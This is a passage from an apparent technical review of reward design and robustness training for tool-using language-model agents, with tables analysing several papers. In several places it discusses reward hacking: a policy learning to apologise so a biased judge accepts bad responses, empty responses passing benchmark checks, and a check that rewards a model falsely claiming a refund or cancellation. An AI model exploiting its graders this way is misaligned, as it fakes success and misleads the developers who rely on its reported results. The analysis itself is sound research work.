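This check accepts both routes and either form of refund. It would also accept an agent that returned everything in the order, because the second condition only requires the bottle to be among the returned items. Zhu and colleagues' checklist for benchmark designers covers this kind of gap. A state check should accept every state that a successful agent could reach and also examine parts of the state unrelated to the task.

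A program can also be too strict. This customer asked for a refund to a credit card, so a refund to the gift card should fail here. If another customer had no preference and the language model wrote a condition that required a credit card, the program would reject every correct refund to a gift card.

A code-based check returns the same result each time it runs on the same state, so a wrong condition produces the same error every time. GRPO can then reinforce incorrect trajectories that pass the check. Yang and colleagues' *EnvSched* is meant to reduce this risk.

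### Rubrics scored by a model

When a language model simulates a tool, there is no database to inspect, so a program can't check the final state. In SynthAgent, Lyu and colleagues therefore use a rubric that lists subgoals, required exchanges with the user and forbidden actions. A judge model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, decides which items each rollout satisfies.

To write the rubric, the pipeline collects four attempts at the task from a larger model, Qwen3-235B. A language model then compares these attempts with the workflow behind the task and extracts the subgoals and the exchanges with the user. If the attempts leave out too much of the workflow, the pipeline drops the task. An earlier step generates the forbidden actions along with the tools.

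One of the printed tasks is a request for a weekly newsletter on behalf of an elderly person. Its rubric has seven subgoals, including transcribing a voice message, finding a quotation and generating an audio narration. Five exchanges are required, and the agent must confirm that a recording lasts no more than 90 seconds before transcribing it.

Two items in this rubric conflict. The agent has to ask whether the user wants an audio narration, but generating one is a subgoal whatever the user answers. If the user says no, a model that skips the narration but completes the other six subgoals and every exchange scores (6/7 + 1)/2 ≈ 0.93. A model that does the same but generates the narration anyway scores 1. The gap is small, but GRPO can magnify it, as it can the gap between the two refund routes.

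The paper's sample rollout for the same task shows how a flawed result can satisfy a rubric. The trained model formats the newsletter first, then generates the narration. The formatting tool has an optional field for a link to the narration, but no link exists yet. The model gives the user the link separately, so the newsletter itself has no audio for readers with poor sight. Every subgoal is still completed, and the rubric does not require the narration to come before the formatting.

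Lyu and colleagues tested the judge's consistency by having it score attempts at 100 tasks six times each. The variance fell as training progressed, which they take as evidence of stable training. Lower variance doesn't show that the scores are right, because a judge can make the same mistake six times. The variance could also fall if the trained model settled into a style that the judge always accepts.

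SynthAgent's training did improve results on benchmarks that don't use its rubrics. The table shows scores for Qwen3-8B on τ²-Bench's three domains and on BFCL's multi-turn tasks:

| Training | Airline | Telecom | Retail | BFCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0 | 8.8 | 32.5 | 28.1 |
| Search and mathematics problems only | 22.0 | 26.1 | 38.2 | 37.9 |
| With tool tasks, nothing hidden | 22.0 | 28.9 | 35.3 | 39.1 |
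| With tool tasks, details hidden from the agent | 34.5 | 38.2 | 57.2 | 42.6 |

Training on tool tasks helped very little until the agent had to ask the user for missing details. Adding the tool tasks then raised τ²-Bench scores by 12 to 19 points over training on search and mathematics problems alone. This is good evidence that hiding details helps, but little evidence about rubrics, because none of these runs compares a rubric with another kind of reward on the same tasks.

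### COVERT's yes-or-no judge

Xu and colleagues give the judge in COVERT a much smaller role. It scores only the tasks with faulty tool outputs or problematic requests. The judge receives the label of the fault, the perturbed conversation, the reference call and the model's response. It then decides, yes or no, whether the response does what the label requires, such as reporting a failed tool.

The judge has a label that marks the tool output as faulty, so it only has to check how the response deals with the fault. This is easier than the policy's task, which includes detecting the fault. Xu and colleagues therefore argue that a small model is sufficient, and they use Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the judge.

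The judge is the untrained 7B model in both runs, so it is a copy of the starting policy in the 7B run and half the policy's size in the 14B run. A judge from the same model family may share the policy's blind spots, for example by scoring a vague apology as a good response. According to the paper, no one has systematically studied how often the judge agrees with people, so its error rates are unknown.

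After a connection error, a model might write, "The price service is down. Tesla is trading at about $250." A careful judge would reject this response because the model invented the price, but a small judge might accept it because the model reported the failure. The small judge might also reject a response in which the model reports the failure and adds a price clearly labelled as coming from memory, though some users would find that helpful.

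The format score may cause a separate problem because it requires a well-formed tool call. The right response to "What's the share price today?" is to ask which company the user means, without calling a tool. Taken literally, the rule would deny the format score to a model that does this, but not to one that makes a pointless call before asking. Xu and colleagues may exempt these tasks, but the paper doesn't mention an exemption.

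### What random judge errors cost

Let $p$ be the share of rollouts that are truly good, $a$ the rate at which the judge accepts good ones and $b$ the rate at which it accepts bad ones. Leaving out the format score, the expected reward is

$$E[R] = pa + (1-p)b = b + (a-b)p$$

For example, if a judge has $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.2$ (invented rates, since nobody has measured COVERT's), and the policy's share of good responses rises by 10 points, from 50% to 60%, the expected reward rises by only 7 points, from 0.55 to 0.62.

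As long as $a$ is greater than $b$ and the errors are random, good rollouts still earn more than bad ones on average, so training pushes in the right direction. It just does so less efficiently. The next table gives the average advantage of good and bad rollouts in a large GRPO group:

| Truly good rollouts | Perfect judge: good / bad | Imperfect judge: good / bad | Accepted rollouts that are good |
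|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +1.00 / −1.00 | +0.70 / −0.70 | 82% |
| 5% | +4.36 / −0.23 | +1.57 / −0.08 | 19% |

When half the rollouts are good, the signal is about 70% as strong as with a perfect judge, so training would need roughly twice as many rollouts ($1/0.7^2 \approx 2$) to get an equally clear signal. The damage is much greater on hard tasks. If only 5% of rollouts are good, about four in five accepted ones are bad, because there are many more bad ones to accept by mistake.

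False acceptances therefore matter most for behaviour that the model rarely shows, which may well include reporting a failed tool before training. Lowering $b$ from 0.2 to 0.05 would raise the share of accepted rollouts that are good from 19% to 49%, while raising $a$ from 0.9 to 1.0 would only raise it to 21%.

### When the errors follow a style

Random scoring errors largely cancel out over many rollouts because the policy can't learn to cause them, unlike errors that depend on how a response is written.

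Suppose the judge accepts 40% of bad responses that contain an apology and none of those that don't. If half the bad responses apologise, the judge accepts 20% of them overall, the same rate as before. If the policy learns to apologise in every bad response, the judge accepts 40% of them. With the share of good responses fixed at 50%, the expected reward rises from 0.55 to 0.65. This gain of 0.10 is larger than the 0.07 the policy would get from raising the share of good responses from 50% to 60%. Apologising is also much easier to learn than recognising a faulty output.

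Training reward rises whether the policy is getting better at the task or at exploiting the judge, so developers can't distinguish the two from a graph of reward. They can have people check a random sample of accepted responses at several points during training. If the share of bad responses in the sample grows while the policy's true success rate is steady or rising, the policy is probably exploiting the judge.

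Verifiers without a judge have the same weakness. In an extreme case from Zhu and colleagues' audit, giving only empty responses, which takes no skill, passes 38% of the airline tasks. They also found a way to score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a programming benchmark, without solving any tasks. Seven of the ten benchmarks they assessed had flaws in how they decide whether an outcome is correct.

Abdelaziz and colleagues looked at what such flaws do in training. Under their coverage score, every additional call is another chance to match a reference step, which is why they penalise excess calls. They trained Qwen3-4B again with changes to this penalty:

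| Penalty for extra calls | BFCL multi-turn | τ²-Bench | T-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts after some slack | 29.0 | 28.6 | 78.2 |
| None | 25.0 | 28.5 | 76.5 |
| Starts at the first extra call | 22.4 | 25.5 | 78.6 |

The strictest penalty did worse than no penalty on two of the three benchmarks, probably because it also penalizes legitimate calls, such as looking up an account before changing it, and so teaches the policy to make fewer of them. That would be a consistent error against a useful way of solving the task. The evidence is only suggestive, though, because the scores in the BFCL column span 6.6 points, about as much as the 6.4-point change from switching the data generator. The experiment also doesn't compare consistent errors with random ones at the same rate, so the case against consistent errors depends mostly on the arithmetic.

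### Rewarding a model for stopping

Abstention is the hardest behaviour to score because it often leaves nothing to inspect. A model that tried every option and one that gave up immediately can leave the database in the same state and send the same final message.

The simplest check is whether the model made a tool call. Abdelaziz and colleagues use this check to score requests that need no call. If a user asks to cancel an order and no tool can do it, a model that explains this earns the full reward, but so does one that falsely claims to have cancelled the order or one that says nothing. These requests make up only about 8% of the training set, so silence isn't a good policy overall, but this part of the reward doesn't favour an honest explanation.

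In BENCH2ROBUST, Chen and colleagues give no reward for stopping at all. Their formula is

$$R = \begin{cases} \text{eff} \times \text{rep} & \text{if the model completes the task} \\ 0.3 \times \dfrac{\text{matched actions}}{\text{required actions}} \times \text{rep} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$$\text{eff} = \max\big(0.3,\; 1 - 0.02 \times \max(0,\, n - 12)\big)$$

Here $n$ is the number of steps, and rep is 1, 0.5 or 0 depending on how much the model repeats itself, with four or more identical calls giving 0. A model that completes a task in 22 steps without repetition is 10 steps over the 12-step limit, so it earns 1 − 0.02 × 10 = 0.8. A model that fails after completing three of four required actions earns 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.225. Without this partial credit, 38% of the training tasks would have given every rollout of the task the same reward.

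Some training tasks are impossible because every useful tool has failed permanently. A model can earn at most partial credit on these tasks. Two rollouts that make the same calls earn the same reward, even if the model then tells the customer in one that the refund system is down and claims in the other that the refund has gone through.

Chen and colleagues chose this design partly because the benchmark's evaluator can't mark an impossible task as passed, so it gives no success signal for stopping. They also worry that a reward for stopping would teach the model to give up too early. Instead, the training prompt includes instructions on when to stop. The researchers don't claim that the model learned to stop from the reward, and they warn that a threshold for handing a task to a person may not transfer to other domains.

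COVERT takes the opposite approach and rewards a model directly for reporting a fault. This distinguishes the honest report from the invented refund, if the judge is correct. But retrying presumably gains nothing in COVERT's replayed environment, so a model can earn the full reward by reporting the first error it sees. That is a poor habit in BENCH2ROBUST, where many errors go away on a second attempt.

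The worry that a model will give up early is justified even with a perfect verifier. In the earlier example, a tool has a 20% chance of being down for the whole task and otherwise fails on 40% of calls. Suppose there is no other tool, completing the task earns a reward of 1, and a model that continues completes the task half the time if the tool isn't down. Stopping earns a reward of $v$ if the tool is down and 0 if it isn't.

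| Errors in a row | Chance that the tool is down | Expected reward for continuing | For stopping, $v = 1$ | For stopping, $v = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 61% | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 80% | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

If a correct stop is worth as much as completing the task, the model does best to give up after one error, even though the tool is probably still working. With $v = 0.5$, it does best to retry once and stop after the second error. With $v = 0$, as in BENCH2ROBUST, it gains nothing by stopping. A reward between zero and the full value of completing the task is therefore a reasonable compromise, but the right size depends on how often tools recover, which varies between services.

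BENCH2ROBUST already has most of what such a reward would need. Its program sets in advance which tools will fail permanently, so a verifier could determine for certain whether stopping was right. The verifier could also require, as a milestone, that the model try the available alternatives first. A judge would then only have to check whether the model's final message tells the customer what failed and that the refund hasn't gone through.

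## What training on perturbed tasks changes

To find out whether perturbed tasks are worth using, a developer has to train the same model twice, once with the perturbations and once without, and keep everything else the same. If every run uses perturbed tasks, a better score could come from reinforcement learning in general. COVERT's experiment lacks the unperturbed run. Comparing ToolRL with ToolRL-DR, a version that Zhou and colleagues trained on perturbed tasks, comes much closer to a fair test.

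### COVERT's scores

Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B with GRPO on COVERT's tasks. At each size they started once from the original model and once from a public version fine-tuned on TOUCAN, a collection of 1.5 million recorded interactions with real MCP tools. The benchmarks' tools don't overlap with the ones in COVERT's tasks. These are the overall scores:

| Training | 7B, BFCL v3 | 7B, ACEBench | 14B, BFCL v3 | 14B, ACEBench |
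|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 42.6 | 56.5 | 53.0 |
| SFT on TOUCAN | 57.0 | 41.8 | 59.5 | 48.8 |
| RL on COVERT | 57.2 | 51.2 | 59.9 | 59.3 |
| SFT, then RL | 59.1 | 53.9 | 62.1 | 61.8 |

Reinforcement learning (RL) raised the score in all eight comparisons, by 2.1 to 13.0 points. On eight other benchmarks, which cover coding, mathematics, knowledge and instruction following, RL lowered scores by at most 1.0 point from the original model. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) lowered the 14B model's score by 6.7 points on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning.

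Xu and colleagues' scores don't support their conclusion that larger models gain more from RL. Starting from the original models, RL raised BFCL scores by 3.1 points at 7B and 3.4 at 14B, but it raised ACEBench scores less at 14B (6.3 points) than at 7B (8.6).

The scores by category show where the 14B model improved:

| Training of the 14B model | BFCL synthetic calls | BFCL multi-turn | BFCL irrelevance | BFCL relevance | ACEBench Normal | ACEBench Special | ACEBench Agent |
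|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.5 | 15.6 | 69.3 | 83.3 | 55.0 | 68.6 | 14.0 |
| SFT on TOUCAN | 85.3 | 18.3 | 76.3 | 66.7 | 61.9 | 27.3 | 24.0 |
| RL on COVERT | 86.8 | 14.9 | 81.2 | 72.2 | 66.5 | 70.4 | 13.0 |
| SFT, then RL | 87.4 | 18.8 | 78.2 | 72.2 | 68.4 | 63.7 | 22.4 |

RL did not improve performance on longer tasks. The multi-turn and Agent scores fell by about a point, and the 7B model's results were similar. Xu and colleagues expected this because COVERT's mock environment doesn't track changes over many turns. SFT did improve performance on longer tasks, and most of that gain remained after RL, which is a good reason to use both.

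### More abstention, or just fewer calls?

Irrelevance detection measures how often the model makes no call when no tool fits, and relevance detection measures how often it makes a call when one does. After RL, irrelevance detection rose from 69.3% to 81.2% and relevance detection fell from 83.3% to 72.2%, as if the model had simply become less likely to call tools.

The fall in relevance detection is very weak evidence that the model became less likely to call tools in general, though. All eight relevance scores in the paper are multiples of 1/18, so the test probably has only 18 cases. In that case, the 14B model went from 15 correct to 13, which could easily be chance. The 7B model's relevance score stayed at 72.2% while its irrelevance score rose from 67.9% to 80.1%. A general drop in tool calls would also have lowered the 14B model's scores on tasks that require a call, but its synthetic-call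 score rose by 3.3 points and its Normal score by 11.5. The model therefore seems to have become better at distinguishing tasks that need a call from those that don't.

### What the Special score measures

Xu and colleagues cite the 7B model's gain in ACEBench's Special category, from 36.5 to 50.7, as evidence that training helped it handle noisy, reformatted and faulty tool outputs. But in Special entries the problem is in the request or the tool list, never in a tool's output. The paper's discussion of the cloud-pricing example fits the category better because it links the Special gains to underspecified requests.

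The 14.2-point gain is therefore evidence for one of COVERT's six families, problematic requests. None of the reported scores isolates the three families that alter a tool's output, so a test with broken tools, such as BENCH2ROBUST, would be needed to find out whether they worked. For the 14B model, the Special score rose by only 1.8 points, so most of its ACEBench gain came from other categories.

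### A prompt that favours the RL model

The 14B model's score in ACEBench's Special category fell from 68.6 to 27.3, apparently because of TOUCAN fine-tuning. The model improved in every other category, so this drop accounts for its lower overall score.

Xu and colleagues suspect that their prompt contributed to the loss. They tested every model with a system prompt that lists the tools and the format of a call but doesn't explain what to do when a value is missing or no tool fits. A model fine-tuned with other prompts may need that instruction, and they acknowledge that a fuller prompt might recover part of the loss.

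Some of the RL models' gain may come from familiarity with the prompt, because they were trained with the exact bare prompt used in the test and the original and fine-tuned models were not. The researchers argue that using this prompt throughout RL training ensures the gains reflect ability and not adaptation to a prompt format, but it seems to do the opposite. Running all four versions with a fuller prompt would show how much of the gain comes from familiarity.

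The same doubt applies to the largest gain in the experiment. Adding RL to the fine-tuned 14B model raised its ACEBench score by 13.0 points, but part of this gain came from the Special category, where the score recovered from 27.3 to 63.7, still below the original model's 68.6.

### The run that COVERT lacks

RL on COVERT's tasks helped, but Xu and colleagues did not also train a model with RL on the unperturbed tasks from stage one, so their experiment can't establish whether the perturbations were responsible. The higher Normal score, for example, could come from general practice in writing valid calls.

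The case that the perturbations caused the gains is strongest for irrelevance detection, because every stage-one task requires a call and only the problematic requests train a model to decline. But SFT on TOUCAN, without any of COVERT's tasks, still achieved about 59% of RL's gain in this category at both model sizes.

The missing run on unperturbed tasks would have been feasible, since the tasks already existed and a 7B run took about 28 hours on eight GPUs. A fair comparison would use tasks that the model sometimes fails, because GRPO provides no training signal on tasks that the model always solves.

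### ToolRL-DR's comparison

The "DR" in ToolRL-DR stands for domain randomisation, a method from robotics. Developers vary a simulator's textures, weights or friction during training, so that real conditions are more likely to fall within the range the robot has practised. Zhou and colleagues similarly vary requests and tool lists.

The experiment uses ToolRL's published method, which trains Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on 4,000 clean tasks, but replaces those tasks with perturbed ones. The new training set draws evenly on 16 of AgentRobustBench's 22 perturbation types. It leaves out the six runtime errors because they occur only when a tool runs, and these training tasks are fixed texts. (*Learning to Act under Noise* instead injects faults while the model acts.) A second training set mixes perturbed and clean tasks about equally.

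The training and test sets share no examples. A model's accuracy on perturbed tasks is its unperturbed accuracy minus the corresponding gap. For clean RL under runtime errors, this is 63.8 − 31.5 = 32.3%.

| Training of Qwen2.5-3B | Unperturbed | Wording | Extra tools | Metadata | Runtime errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 59.4% | 41.3% | 16.2% | 37.1% |
| SFT, clean tasks | 59.8% | 57.9% | 41.4% | 15.5% | 2.1% |
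| RL, clean tasks | 63.8% | 61.8% | 49.5% | 18.8% | 32.3% |
| RL, half perturbed | 65.8% | 60.9% | 50.6% | 29.5% | 42.6% |
| RL, all perturbed | 64.3% | 63.4% | 49.6% | 31.2% | 41.2% |

Compared with clean RL, training on perturbed tasks alone reduced the metadata gap from 45.0 to 33.1 points and the runtime-error gap from 31.5 to 23.1, without lowering unperturbed accuracy. Both reductions are statistically significant. The gap from extra tools was nearly unchanged, going from 14.3 to 14.7 points.

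The results only partly fit the dose response that Zhou and colleagues describe, in which more perturbed data brings smaller losses. The model trained on half-perturbed data falls between the other two on metadata, but it has the largest gap of the three on wording and does as well as the fully perturbed model under runtime errors. Perturbing half the data seems to have been about enough.

The comparison isn't perfectly controlled. For the clean model, Zhou and colleagues used the checkpoint that Qian and colleagues released rather than training it again. They chose their own checkpoints partly using 79 perturbed validation tasks, which favours models that handle perturbations. They describe the training code as unchanged, but their release includes a patch to one function in the reward code, and they don't explain in the paper what the patch does.

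The margins of error also account only for the choice of test tasks. A second training run with a different random seed might score differently. The half-perturbed and fully perturbed models are separate runs with similar results, which makes a lucky run less likely, but the comparison still uses only one 3B model trained on clean tasks.

### Better reading, or a rule about suffixes?

On the metadata tasks, most of which ask for a cheap or fast option, the gains differ greatly between the naming patterns:

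| Naming pattern | Clean RL | RL, all perturbed |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising suffix on the distractor | 19.6% | 42.7% |
| Neutral suffix on the distractor | 35.3% | 45.6% |
| Abbreviated name on the reference tool | 6.6% | 12.9% |

Before training on perturbed tasks, an advertising suffix such as `_Budget` lowered the score by about 16 points compared with a neutral suffix. After training, the drop was 3 points. We would expect this if the model had learned to use the descriptions and ignore the advertising.

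A learned shortcut would also explain this result. In the first two patterns, the suffix always appears on the distractor and never on the correct tool, in both training and testing, so a model could score well by avoiding suffixes without reading any prices. Tasks that put `_Budget` on the cheaper tool would separate the two explanations, but the benchmark has none.

A further experiment suggests that at least some of the improvement extends to kinds of perturbation that are missing from the training data. Zhou and colleagues trained two more models on equally large sets. One set had perturbed wording and extra tools, and the other had perturbed metadata as well. On the metadata tasks, the first model scored 23.0% and the second 30.3%, compared with 18.8% for clean RL. Training on other perturbations therefore helped a little, by 4.2 points (95% interval 1.6 to 6.8), and including perturbed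 metadata added another 7.3 points. The second difference is the best-controlled result in the paper, because the same team trained both models with the same settings.

Clean RL raised accuracy on tasks with extra tools from 41.3% to 49.5% without making the model larger. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the model's capacity sets the limit on these tasks, because the composition of the training data made no difference. Capacity may limit progress beyond that gain, but an experiment on a single model size can't show it.

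### Recovering from errors that training never included

The improvement under runtime errors is the most surprising result, because no tool failed during training. The gap was 23.7 points for the untrained model, 31.5 after clean RL and 23.1 after perturbed RL. Judged by the gap alone, perturbed training only undid the harm from clean training, but it also raised accuracy to 41.2%, from 37.1% for the untrained model.

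The results for each error are more informative:

| Error after the first call | Untrained | Clean RL | RL, all perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 54.3% | 47.7% | 54.8% |
| Rate limit | 19.1% | 7.0% | 19.1% |
| Rejected login | 19.6% | 10.6% | 21.6% |
| Server error | 39.7% | 33.7% | 47.2% |
| Malformed response | 54.3% | 56.8% | 59.3% |
| Changed schema | 35.7% | 38.2% | 45.2% |

The benchmark gives credit only if the model makes the correct call on its next turn. That makes sense after a timeout, but repeating a call is usually pointless after a rejected login and rarely helps immediately after a rate-limit error. The login and rate-limit errors account for about 43% of the improvement over clean RL.

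Without them, the comparison is fairer, and average accuracy is 46.0% for the untrained model, 44.1% after clean RL and 51.6% after perturbed RL. Clean RL did little harm, and perturbed RL modestly improved on both.

All of these models do worse than a simple program that repeats the model's first call unchanged. Because the timeout occurs only once, that program would restore the model's unperturbed accuracy, about 64% for the two RL models. In a harder version of the test, the timeout can recur up to three times, and the clean RL model's accuracy falls from 47.7% to 14.6%. Zhou and colleagues don't report this test for the perturbed model, although it would be a good check of whether that model really is more persistent.

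### Wrong calls and missing calls

Zhou and colleagues sorted the failures by whether the model made a wrong call or no call at all. Wrong calls usually went to the same tool with slightly changed arguments. When a model made no call, it often told the user that the tool seemed to have failed and suggested trying later. Converting their percentages into counts gives:

| Next turn after the error | Clean RL | RL, all perturbed |
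|---|---|---|
| Correct call | 386 | 492 |
| Wrong call | 428 | 462 |
| No call | 380 | 240 |
| Total | 1,194 | 1,194 |

Among failures, the share with no tool call fell from 47.0% to 34.2%, and the share with a wrong call rose from 53.0% to 65.8%. The rise in the wrong-call share is less serious than it looks, because wrong calls increased by only 34, while correct calls increased by 106.

The model trained on perturbed tasks tried again more often and was slightly more accurate when it did (51.6% correct against 47.4%). At 47.4% accuracy, its 954 attempts would have produced about 452 correct calls. So roughly 66 of its 106 extra successes came from trying more often and 40 from higher accuracy.

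Zhou and colleagues attribute the improvement to a more persistent retry policy. The counts fit this explanation, but they also fit a model that has become more likely to call tools in any situation. Most of the training perturbations require a correct tool to copy or relabel, so the perturbed set may contain fewer tasks where the model should answer in plain text. AgentRobustBench wouldn't show whether the model calls tools on such tasks, because every task in it requires a call. BFCL's irrelevance test, which COVERT's models were evaluated on, would be a useful check.

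### Clean RL on other models

Zhou and colleagues also tested the versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-3B that ToolRL trained on clean tasks. The table compares each model before and after this RL training, with 95% margins of error for the gaps.

| Model | Unperturbed accuracy | Runtime-error gap, points | Accuracy under runtime errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 57.3% → 70.4% | 20.5 ± 7.3 → 37.9 ± 7.0 | 36.8% → 32.5% |
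| Qwen2.5-3B | 60.8% → 63.8% | 23.7 ± 7.3 → 31.5 ± 7.1 | 37.1% → 32.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 51.8% → 62.8% | 17.4 ± 7.3 → 29.6 ± 7.4 | 34.3% → 33.2% |

The gap widened in all three models, by 8 to 17 points. For Qwen2.5-3B, the margins of error overlap enough that the change could be due to chance. In the other two models, most of the widening comes from higher accuracy on unperturbed tasks.

Accuracy under runtime errors fell by 4.3, 4.8 and 1.2 points. The margin of error for each change is roughly ±4 points, so the Llama result is compatible with no change and the other two drops only slightly exceed the margin. The safest reading is that clean RL made the models better at choosing a first call but no better at recovering when that call failed. The 1.5B and Llama models have no versions trained on perturbed tasks, so we don't know whether such training would help them as it helped Qwen2.5-3B.

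### SFT and the missing fourth model

SFT on clean tasks had a far larger effect than any of these. The fine-tuned 3B model was about as accurate as the untrained one when tools worked, but it recovered from only 2.1% of runtime errors. Its recovery rate was 3.5% or less for every type of error, including timeouts, where the untrained model's rate was 54.3%.

The training records could plausibly explain the result. If they almost always show a tool output followed by an answer, the model learns by imitation to write an answer after any output, including an error message. Zhou and colleagues don't break down this model's failures, so it is unclear how many were missing calls. They take the result as a reason to prefer training on the model's own rollouts.

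Testing that conclusion would require a fourth model, fine-tuned on perturbed tasks. Without it, the experiment shows that perturbed data helps RL and that clean SFT does much worse than clean RL under runtime errors, but not whether SFT on perturbed records would have fixed the problem with fewer resources. The paper's description of its answer parser mentions a model called "SFT-Robust", which may be this model, but the results don't include it.

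## Training with faults injected during rollouts

A model trained on ToolRL-DR's fixed texts gets no practice at recovering from a failed tool. For that, it needs to encounter faults during its own rollouts, early enough that it can still react. In the one direct test of adding faults to every rollout, the model did worse than one trained without any faults. Both of the main systems for this kind of training keep at least half of each task's rollouts free of faults.

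### Clean and noisy rollouts of one task

One of these systems is NoisyAgent, which Chen and colleagues describe in *Learning to Act under Noise*. The model attempts each task many times in parallel, and only some of these attempts contain noise. To add noise to the request, a language model, Qwen2.5-72B, changes the simulated user's instructions before the attempt starts so that the user is vague or inconsistent, or adds irrelevant detail. To add noise to the tools, the same language model changes some of their outputs during the attempt, turning them into errors or making them incomplete, misleading or padded. The user's underlying goal stays the same, and a separate evaluator model scores every attempt against the task's rubric.

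Mixing clean and noisy rollouts in one group distorts GRPO's comparison between attempts. Suppose four clean rollouts earn 1, 1, 1, 0 and four noisy rollouts of the same task earn 1, 0, 0, 0. Over all eight, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so every success gets an advantage of +1 and every failure gets −1. The advantage then averages +0.5 for the clean rollouts and −0.5 for the noisy ones. This difference comes from which attempts had broken tools, and the model doesn't control that.

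NoisyAgent instead computes the advantages separately within each set:

$$\hat{A}_i^{\text{clean}} = \frac{r_i - \mu_{\text{clean}}}{\sigma_{\text{clean}}}, \qquad \hat{A}_j^{\text{noise}} = \frac{r_j - \mu_{\text{noise}}}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}}$$

The clean mean is 0.75, the noisy mean is 0.25, and both standard deviations are about 0.433.

| Rollout | Advantage, all eight pooled | Advantage, separate sets |
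|---|---|---|
| Clean success | +1 | +0.58 |
| Clean failure | −1 | −1.73 |
| Noisy success | +1 | +1.73 |
| Noisy failure | −1 | −0.58 |

A success under noise now counts three times as much as a clean success. Pooling clean and noisy rollouts differs most from keeping them in separate sets when every clean rollout succeeds and every noisy one fails. Pooling would then make everything the model did under noise less likely, including sensible retries, while separate sets would give no training signal.

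Separate sets work poorly when one is very small. With only two noisy rollouts, the advantages are +1 and −1 if the rewards differ at all, and 0 otherwise.

### When to add more noise

Training starts without noise, and noisy rollouts never exceed half the total. For each type of noise, Chen and colleagues compare the success rates of clean and noisy rollouts on the same tasks. If the gap is below 0.05, they increase that noise type's difficulty and its share of the rollouts. Harder noise means more frequent tool faults and more awkward users. The gap can't be measured before the first noisy rollout, so something else has to trigger the first increase. According to the paper's appendix, the share of noise rises when performance levels off.

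A gap of five points is hard to measure from one training step. The paper's appendix gives 16 tasks per step with 32 rollouts each, so at most 256 rollouts are noisy. If about half of all rollouts succeed, the margin of error on the gap could be as large as 9 points. The main text instead gives 32 tasks with 64 rollouts each, which would reduce the margin to about 4 points. Splitting the rollouts by noise type makes the estimate even less certain. A true gap of 10 points could therefore pass the test by chance unless the system averages over many steps, and Chen and colleagues don't specify an averaging window.

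### What NoisyAgent's training achieved

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B and tested them on τ²-Bench and VitaBench, with and without noise from AgentNoiseBench. For comparison, they trained the same models on clean rollouts only, using GRPO and two variants. NoisyAgent builds on one of these variants, GSPO, which clips the probability ratio of a whole rollout rather than of each token. The table gives success rates in per cent for τ²-Bench's retail tasks and the average over all six domains.

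| Model and training | Retail, clean | Retail, noisy | Six domains, clean | Six domains, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 35.3 | 24.1 | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSPO | 46.5 | 31.8 | 28.6 | 22.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, NoisyAgent | 47.6 | 36.4 | 29.9 | 25.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 49.1 | 31.1 | 28.7 | 21.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, GSPO | 58.6 | 37.7 | 35.9 | 27.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, NoisyAgent | 60.3 | 43.2 | 37.7 | 32.1 |

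On Retail, the 8B model's robustness gap was 11.2 points before training, 14.7 after GSPO and 11.2 after noise training. Noise training left the gap unchanged because it raised accuracy by 12.3 points in both conditions.

Ordinary reinforcement learning accounts for much of the improvement under noise. Over the six domains, GSPO raised the 8B model's noisy score by 7.2 points, and noise training added another 3.8. For the 32B model, the gains were 6.0 and 4.7 points. But ToolRL's clean training slightly lowered accuracy under runtime errors. This may be because ToolRL's tasks are fixed texts, while NoisyAgent's clean rollouts run in working environments, where the model has to deal with the results of its own bad calls.

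NoisyAgent had the highest average success rate of any method in all six domains, at both model sizes, with and without noise. These 24 results are not independent evidence, because the scores for each size seem to come from a single trained model. The paper's four repetitions measure variation between test runs, but a second training run might give different results.

The test noise was also very similar to the training noise. Eight of the paper's twelve authors worked on AgentNoiseBench, and the two projects classify noise in nearly the same way. The results are therefore good evidence that a model can learn to handle the kinds of noise it trains on. Testing the model on another group's benchmark could show whether it copes better with other faults too.

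The test tasks also may not have been new to the models. The main text describes synthetic training environments, but the appendix lists training tasks from the same τ²-Bench and VitaBench domains that the researchers used for testing. If the two sets overlap, every trained model's scores are too high. The comparison between NoisyAgent and GSPO would still be fair, but it would show less about performance on unfamiliar tasks.

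After noise training, the 8B model also made fewer tool calls on noisy retail tasks (11.4 on average, against 13.7 after GSPO) and wrote almost twice as much text (4,248 tokens, against 2,180). Chen and colleagues interpret this as more efficient and clearer interaction. But the text also nearly doubled on clean tasks, where the number of calls barely changed, so some of the extra text may just be wordiness.

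In one example, a customer asks to return a keyboard and a mouse. The untrained model finds both orders and gets the customer's confirmation, but then starts recommending desk lamps and never makes the return. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in 78% of the 23 retail tasks that only the noise-trained model solved under noise. However, they compared the noise-trained model with the untrained one, so training without noise might also have fixed the problem.

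### Which parts of the method matter

Chen and colleagues removed parts of NoisyAgent one at a time and tested the 8B model on VitaBench's food-delivery tasks:

| Training | Noisy | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 21.50 | 22.25 |
| No gradual increase in difficulty | 20.00 | 21.50 |
| No noise | 16.00 | 21.25 |
| Noise in every rollout | 13.25 | 14.75 |
| Untrained model | 11.75 | 13.75 |

Adding noise to every rollout removed almost all the benefit of training, even on clean tasks, probably because too few attempts succeeded for GRPO to learn from. It may also have disabled the schedule, which depends on the gap between clean and noisy rollouts.

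The evidence for the gradual schedule is much weaker. Removing it lowered the score by 1.5 points, which could easily be due to chance. That is about six of 400 attempts if the set has 100 tasks, as the scores suggest.

None of these runs isolates the effect of computing advantages separately for clean and noisy rollouts. Isolating it would require a run with the same mix of rollouts but a single average pooled over both kinds.

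### BENCH2ROBUST's training

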